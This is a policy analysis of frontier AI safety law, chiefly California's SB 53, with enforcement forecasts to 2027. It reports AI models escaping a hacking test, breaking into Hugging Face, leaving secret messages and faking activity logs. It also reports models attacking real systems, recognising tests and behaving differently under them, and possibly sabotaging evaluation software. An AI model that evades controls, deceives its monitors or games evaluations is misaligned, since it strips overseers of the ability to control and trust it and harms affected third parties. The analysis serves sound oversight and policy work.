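Lawmakers also weakened Wiener's second bill before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions to opponents. Lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

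These changes were compromises made before enactment, so they were not dilution. They still matter for judging the law's performance because the narrower definition of an incident later determined whether OpenAI had to file a report.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety policies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these safeguards as measures to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

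OpenAI replied that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

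SB 53 contains no safeguard standard of its own, so the wording of OpenAI's framework matters a great deal. If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, OpenAI broke the law on the day of the release, regardless of how autonomous the model was. If the framework also requires autonomy, a court would have to decide whether the model had it, and OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To win, OpenAI would therefore need to be right about both what the framework requires and how autonomous the model was.

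Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. If a judge disagreed, two legal principles could be relevant, because a safety framework is somewhat like a contract, in that the company writes it, and somewhat like a penal law, in that the state enforces it with penalties. Courts usually read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but they tend to read an unclear penal law in favour of the accused, which would favour OpenAI.

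SB 53 excuses misleading statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. If OpenAI sincerely misread its framework, it could therefore still have violated the law, though the penalty would probably be lower. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release, since SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

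In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 7 December Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). His statement doesn't reveal whether the office has examined GPT-5.3-Codex. Until the office or a court takes a position, other developers have to guess how strictly the state will interpret their frameworks, which makes vague promises look safer than precise ones.

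### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

OpenAI models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Snow did not specify in the quoted remark which conditions were missing, but the answer is mostly in the statute's text. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and any one of them is enough to require a report.

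| Kind of incident | Further condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft | The incident "results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | By definition, more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The intruding models gained access to five customer datasets |
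| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | The loss of control causes "death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but no injury was reported |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

The third row shows the widest gap. OpenAI lost control of its models, but the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. An escaped model could destroy $900 million worth of data without meeting any of the first three definitions.

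The fourth definition requires no injury, and it is less clear that the state was right about it. The statute excludes evaluations only from this definition, and only if they were designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. As KQED itself notes, nobody told the models to leave the test environment.

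There was also evidence of deception. The research group METR, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Its report came out in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may have judged the incident on weaker evidence.

The remaining question is whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The state can reasonably argue that it didn't, because stealing the answers to a test is far from causing $1 billion in damage. But the text doesn't require that conclusion, since this definition concerns risk rather than damage already done, and the statute lists both unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as routes to catastrophe.

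The emergency office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that lawmakers did not intend for AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53. The volume of breach notices under the GDPR shows why such a limit makes sense. However, an attack that a frontier model carries out on another company on its own is hardly a routine cybersecurity incident. Newsom's office added that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

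Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said that none of the frontier companies had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She also said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The statute makes compliance hard to check because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office doesn't have to publish anonymised totals until 2027. Those totals will omit every event that a developer decided was not reportable.

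Soon after the incident, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong, but he later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. This is plausible, because the vetoed bill would have required reports of incidents that raised the risk of serious harm, even if no one had been injured. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake.

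Even under a broader definition, the 15 days would begin only when the developer discovers an incident, as with Europe's 72-hour deadline for data breaches. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

SB 53's framework requirements might also apply, in addition to its reporting duty. A developer's framework must cover internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and the developer must comply with it. The finding that OpenAI had nothing to report therefore doesn't show whether it followed its framework.

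### The attorney general's case under older laws

States began acting without a special AI statute. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded an account of the incident from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The states also told the company to stop the testing that had led to the hack, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. On 24 August Alabama announced a subpoena and an investigation under its consumer protection laws.

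California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit arms, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, in San Francisco.

The lawsuit rests on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a public road. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company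 instead used a flawed test environment and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped.

OpenAI had also told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. In a statement to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

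Turning to general law has advantages for the state. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so an event below its reporting threshold can still be illegal. SB 53 offers only money penalties for violations by developers, whereas Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. A ban on misleading the public is also harder to challenge as compelled speech than the reports required by the law at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, and less exposed to the federal executive order against state AI laws.

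The size of any penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled. With a million misled customers, the theoretical maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

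However, general law is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. The state got its information late and with difficulty. California issued its subpoena ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the complaint says the company answered with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A duty that covered the incident would have required a report to the state within 15 days of the incident's discovery.

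Developers also get less warning of what the law requires. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't say how to isolate a model during a test, so a judge would decide afterwards whether OpenAI's precautions were unfair or created a nuisance. Such cases can take many years. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers under public nuisance law, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began.

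Alabama's investigation shows that a state can demand answers from a frontier developer without a law like SB 53. Such a law may still make a case under general law easier to prove, because it forces companies to publish specific promises. A prosecutor can check a written commitment to monitor every test against the company's records, but a general assurance that safety comes first is much harder to disprove.

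Bonta has also influenced OpenAI through the state's supervision of charities. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that his office won safety concessions when the company restructured. This influence doesn't extend to developers that never had a nonprofit parent.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to weaken it, and the amendments became law in March 2026.

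| | California, SB 53 | New York, as passed in June 2025 | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | Revenue above $500 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
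| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | Mostly actual injury or catastrophe | Evidence of an increased risk of serious harm was enough | Largely California's definition |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The version that passed in June 2025 also banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed this ban, which was the closest either state came to an outcome duty for frontier AI.

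New York's changes count as dilution because lawmakers had already passed the stronger text, whereas California made very similar concessions before its final vote. The distinction reflects when the bargaining took place more than how well the public is protected. Both states cut the maximum penalty for a first violation by 90 percent, to $1 million.

New York still has a shorter reporting deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and a dedicated office. But the deadline applies only to reportable events, and the amended law borrows so much from California's definition that it probably wouldn't have required a report on the Hugging Face incident either. *Trust but Verify* says SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. As more states copy California's approach, developers face fewer conflicting rules, but a gap in one state's definition can spread to the others.

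### Proposals to tighten the law

OpenAI itself asked for a stronger SB 53 on 21 August, a month after it disclosed the incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

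The amendment OpenAI has requested would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, but not much more. A model that took over its own developer's network would apparently not meet OpenAI's definition unless it also threatened someone else's data. The complaint describes such an event, in which experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. Still, the request is a real change of position, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to want the amendment passed. It already faces pressure to disclose its own incidents, and the amendment would require its competitors to disclose theirs.

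Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* announced a more ambitious proposal, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 4 December. Becker introduced the bill three days later with Bonta's support. Focal News reports that it would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, including how much computing power they devote to safety and how much to improving capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, restoring some of the outside checking that lawmakers had removed from SB 53.

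The bill would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would cap the share of computing power that companies could devote to it and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. Newsom had rejected the idea of shutdown plans when he vetoed SB 1047.

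Becker said his bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he did not name, and that the cost of independent evaluation was still undecided. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. To do that well, it would need to understand how companies divide computing power between research projects, which is far more technical than receiving incident reports. It would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement at companies where AI already writes much of the code.

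## How are frontier AI duties likely to be softened in practice?

The duties already enacted are simpler than the computing caps proposed in California, but each could be weakened in a different way. A frontier developer may have to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents, give evaluators access to its models, and restrict or withdraw a dangerous one. California's SB 53 covers the framework and the incident reports. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model or order its withdrawal, but SB 53 gives officials neither power.

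### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The forecasts in the table are inferences from older technology laws and the first disputes over frontier AI. The confidence figures are subjective estimates.

| Duty | Stage most likely to fail | Precedent | Forecast for 31 December 2027 | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (SB 53) | Detailed rules, because the law sets no minimum content | New York City's bias audits, which had no pass mark | At least two of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI will have dropped a commitment in their current frameworks or made it conditional | 75% | At least four of the five keep every commitment |
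| Follow the framework (SB 53) | Proof | The unresolved dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex | California will have won no penalty, in court or by settlement, for a breach of a framework | 80% | A judgment or settlement that includes one |
| Report incidents (SB 53) | Detection, and a narrow definition | Facebook's low count of NetzDG complaints | The state's first published total will show fewer than ten critical safety incidents reported by developers | 75% | A total of ten or more |
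| Give evaluators access (AI Act) | Investigation | New York employers, which chose and paid their own auditors | The Commission will not have announced a compulsory evaluation of a model | 70% | An announcement of one |
| Restrict or withdraw a model (AI Act) | Decision | Ireland's ban on TikTok's data transfers, which a judge suspended and the High Court sent back | The Commission will not have ordered a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | 90% | An order, even if a court later suspends it |

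### Frameworks that companies can rewrite

Almost every large developer will probably publish a framework, because publishing one takes little effort and anyone can see if it is missing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The frameworks' contents are more likely to be weakened than the duty to publish, because companies write the frameworks themselves.

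Anthropic has already revised its main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in a way that critics consider a retreat. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53. Calvin says the third version abandoned the company's promises to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He adds that Anthropic also wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

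Under SB 53, a company that rewrites its framework also rewrites part of its own legal duty. Companies need some flexibility because a safeguard designed for one model may be useless for the next, but they may also use it to weaken their commitments. Anyone can check whether they do by comparing the published versions of the framework.

Breaches are harder to prove when the framework relies on the company's judgment. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced an updated threshold. A prosecutor would therefore have to establish which version applied and show that the company had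 misjudged its own model.

A missing safeguard is much easier to prove. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the same document, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters, which involved chemical and biological risks and which it had not noticed earlier. Disclosures like this could give the attorney general a simple case. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could also end in a settlement that covers SB 53. Because of these two possibilities, the forecast of no penalty is well short of certain.

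### Incidents that a developer does not find

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so the number of reports depends on how hard developers look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one search in detail. The company scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. The scan missed some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting records to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in from January.

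Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9 percent), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A company that had stopped after the first scan would have reported fewer incidents and looked safer. Facebook gained a similar advantage by leaving most complaints out of its NetzDG report.

The state's total will rarely include even the incidents that developers find. California decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, and by the same reasoning Anthropic probably would not have to report its four incidents. A low total would support the forecast, but it would not show that 2026 was a safe year. Comparing the total with the incidents companies have disclosed voluntarily would give a better idea of how many the reporting duty misses.

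### What evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator can find weaknesses in a developer's own risk assessment, as METR did in its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

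The reviewers read the internal version of the risk report. Examples withheld from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the overall risk was low, but a regulator or journalist with only the public text would have overestimated one of the main safeguards.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. The terms have since improved. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

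METR had new access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. The commercial reason is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see.

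All of this access is voluntary. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, and no legal consequence followed. The Commission can compel access under the AI Act, but it has less reason to when companies cooperate with evaluators they choose themselves. Compulsory evaluation therefore looks unlikely by the end of 2027, though an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic could quickly change the odds.

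### Why a passed test may prove little

An AI model can learn to recognise tests, and behave differently during them, without anyone intending it. Investigators may then find no deliberate decision to prove, whereas in Volkswagen's case they could point to software that the company had installed in its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published new evidence of the problem on 2 December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warns that several properties that let developers oversee their models are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

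A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, which counts only cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, Anthropic found this in 43 percent of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

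The size of that effect determines how much a passed test is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator sees a 20 percent chance that a model is unsafe. A safe model passes a certain test 95 percent of the time. An unsafe one passes 30 percent of the time, unless it recognises the test and then behaves as well as a safe one. If unsafe models never recognise the test, a pass reduces the chance that this model is unsafe to

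(0.2 × 0.30) / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7 percent.

If an unsafe model recognises the test 43 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only to 13 percent. If it recognises the test 96 percent of the time, that chance stays just below 20 percent, so the regulator learns almost nothing. The 96 percent case is deliberately extreme because it assumes that an unsafe model always changes its behaviour when it suspects a test.

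Some evaluators already consider their results too unreliable to use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness they measure.

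Test awareness also makes evidence of bad behaviour easier to dispute. In a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July, an earlier model, Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A company could answer that the model believed its targets were simulated. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often did reason this way, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

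Newer models behaved better in the reruns. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of the test explains the improvement.

In a legal dispute, uncertainty about whether test results reflect a model's behaviour in use would mostly help the developer. A company accused of negligence can point to the tests its model passed, while the regulator needs records of how the model behaves in use, which the company holds. The EU's code of practice tries to allow for this uncertainty. According to Apollo Research (2026), signatories must use test methods that minimise the risk of deception, including deliberate underperformance, and must leave safety margins for uncertain results. Policy researchers also want developers to keep models' written reasoning readable,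 because much of the evidence of deliberate underperformance comes from it (IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*).

### Ordering a model off the market

An order to withdraw a model would probably cost a developer more than any fine, so the developer would fight it hardest. The developer could argue, as TikTok did in Ireland, that compliance would cost billions. The Commission would have to respond with evidence that the model is dangerous, some of it from tests that the model may have recognised as tests.

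Companies can also make an order unnecessary by acting first. Amodei lists the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model among the safety measures that cost the company money (Mowshowitz). The AI Office could obtain a similar delay in a confidential dialogue, but outsiders could not tell whether the law had caused it. The forecast is most likely to be wrong if a model does serious harm in Europe and its provider refuses to act.

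### What the penalties are worth

At SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of revenue, or $1 million, against 3 percent, or $15 million, under the EU rule. The expected penalty is much lower in both places. Suppose that a breach has a 0.3 chance of discovery, that the authority brings a case over a quarter of the breaches it learns of, and that 60 percent of those cases end in a penalty that survives appeal. These invented figures give an overall chance of

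0.3 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.045,

or 4.5 percent. Even if the authority always imposed the maximum, the expected penalty would be $45,000 in California and $675,000 in the EU. To match the EU, California would need a 67.5 percent chance of collecting.

The difference is greater for larger companies because California's maximum penalty does not rise with revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum is $600 million, so the expected penalty at the same odds is $27 million. In California it is still $45,000, unless the state can show many separate violations.

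Delaying a release can easily cost more than this. If a one-week delay cost a tenth of that week's revenue, the smaller company would lose about $960,000 and the larger one about $38 million. A developer whose only reason to delay was the risk of a fine would therefore release on time under either law.

Developers have other reasons to be careful, including the need to keep customers' trust and the risk of private lawsuits. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has filed registration papers with the US securities regulator, the usual step before selling shares to the public. Shareholders of a listed company can sue over materially misleading statements, and a suit against a company of Anthropic's size could cost it far more than SB 53's penalty.

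### Where the comparison with older laws breaks down

Enforcement should be easier for frontier AI than for data protection in some respects, because one central EU body oversees a small number of companies. Journalists and rival developers also watch frontier companies far more closely than anyone watches an employer's hiring software.

AI companies' interests are also less uniform than those of advertising companies, which did not campaign for a stricter GDPR. Sivan-Sevilla argues in The Regulatory Review that companies resist rules that threaten their income, and AI companies may resist an order to hold back a profitable model. But Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and OpenAI now wants the law to cover incidents during testing.

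Other differences between frontier AI and older technologies make the record of older laws too optimistic a guide. Illinois courts had 15 years to turn a neglected biometric law into one that was expensive to violate, and fingerprint scanners changed little in that time. A frontier model may be obsolete before a court first hears a case about it. Outsiders also have less information, since nobody outside Anthropic could have found the January break-in by counting documents on its website.

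Sivan-Sevilla would replace vague duties with indicators of compliance that software can check. This could work for measuring the computing power used in training or confirming that a company kept its logs. It would not settle whether a risk is acceptable, and most framework disputes are likely to be about that question.

AI could make enforcement cheaper. No human team could have read the 9.2 million records that Claude reviewed for Anthropic, and a regulator with access to such records could run a similar search. The regulator would then depend on the kind of system it was investigating. IAPS points out that developers already use models to debug the software that tests those models, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity to sabotage the results.

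### What could make the duties stricter

Serious incidents are the strongest pressure for tighter rules. *Trust but Verify* predicts that they will become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, and says California should make sure it receives enough information about them. There is roughly a 65 percent chance that California will broaden SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident by the end of 2027. This too is an inference, based on the fact that OpenAI and the law's author both favour changes.

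Congress could strengthen or weaken these duties. The Great American AI Act, a mid-2026 draft, would have required safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as California's (ArcaMax). It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

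In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the bill, hopes for a competitive market of independent verifiers (Capitol Releases). New York City's experience suggests that if developers choose their verifiers, competition may reward the most lenient ones.

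By 4 December, three major AI proposals were pending in Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

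A requirement for approval is weaker when the agency responsible lacks the capacity to assess what it approves. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) predicted this problem for a similar proposal, under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would assess models before release. It expected the requirement to bind only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI fell behind, officials would have to delay releases or approve models they had barely tested. The institute also noted that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than private ones.

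All three proposals will have to start again when a new Congress meets in January 2027. The chance that any of them becomes law by the end of that year is perhaps 20 percent, which is again an inference. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in mid-2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, around the end of 2028. Companies would have as much time to seek a postponement as they had in Colorado.
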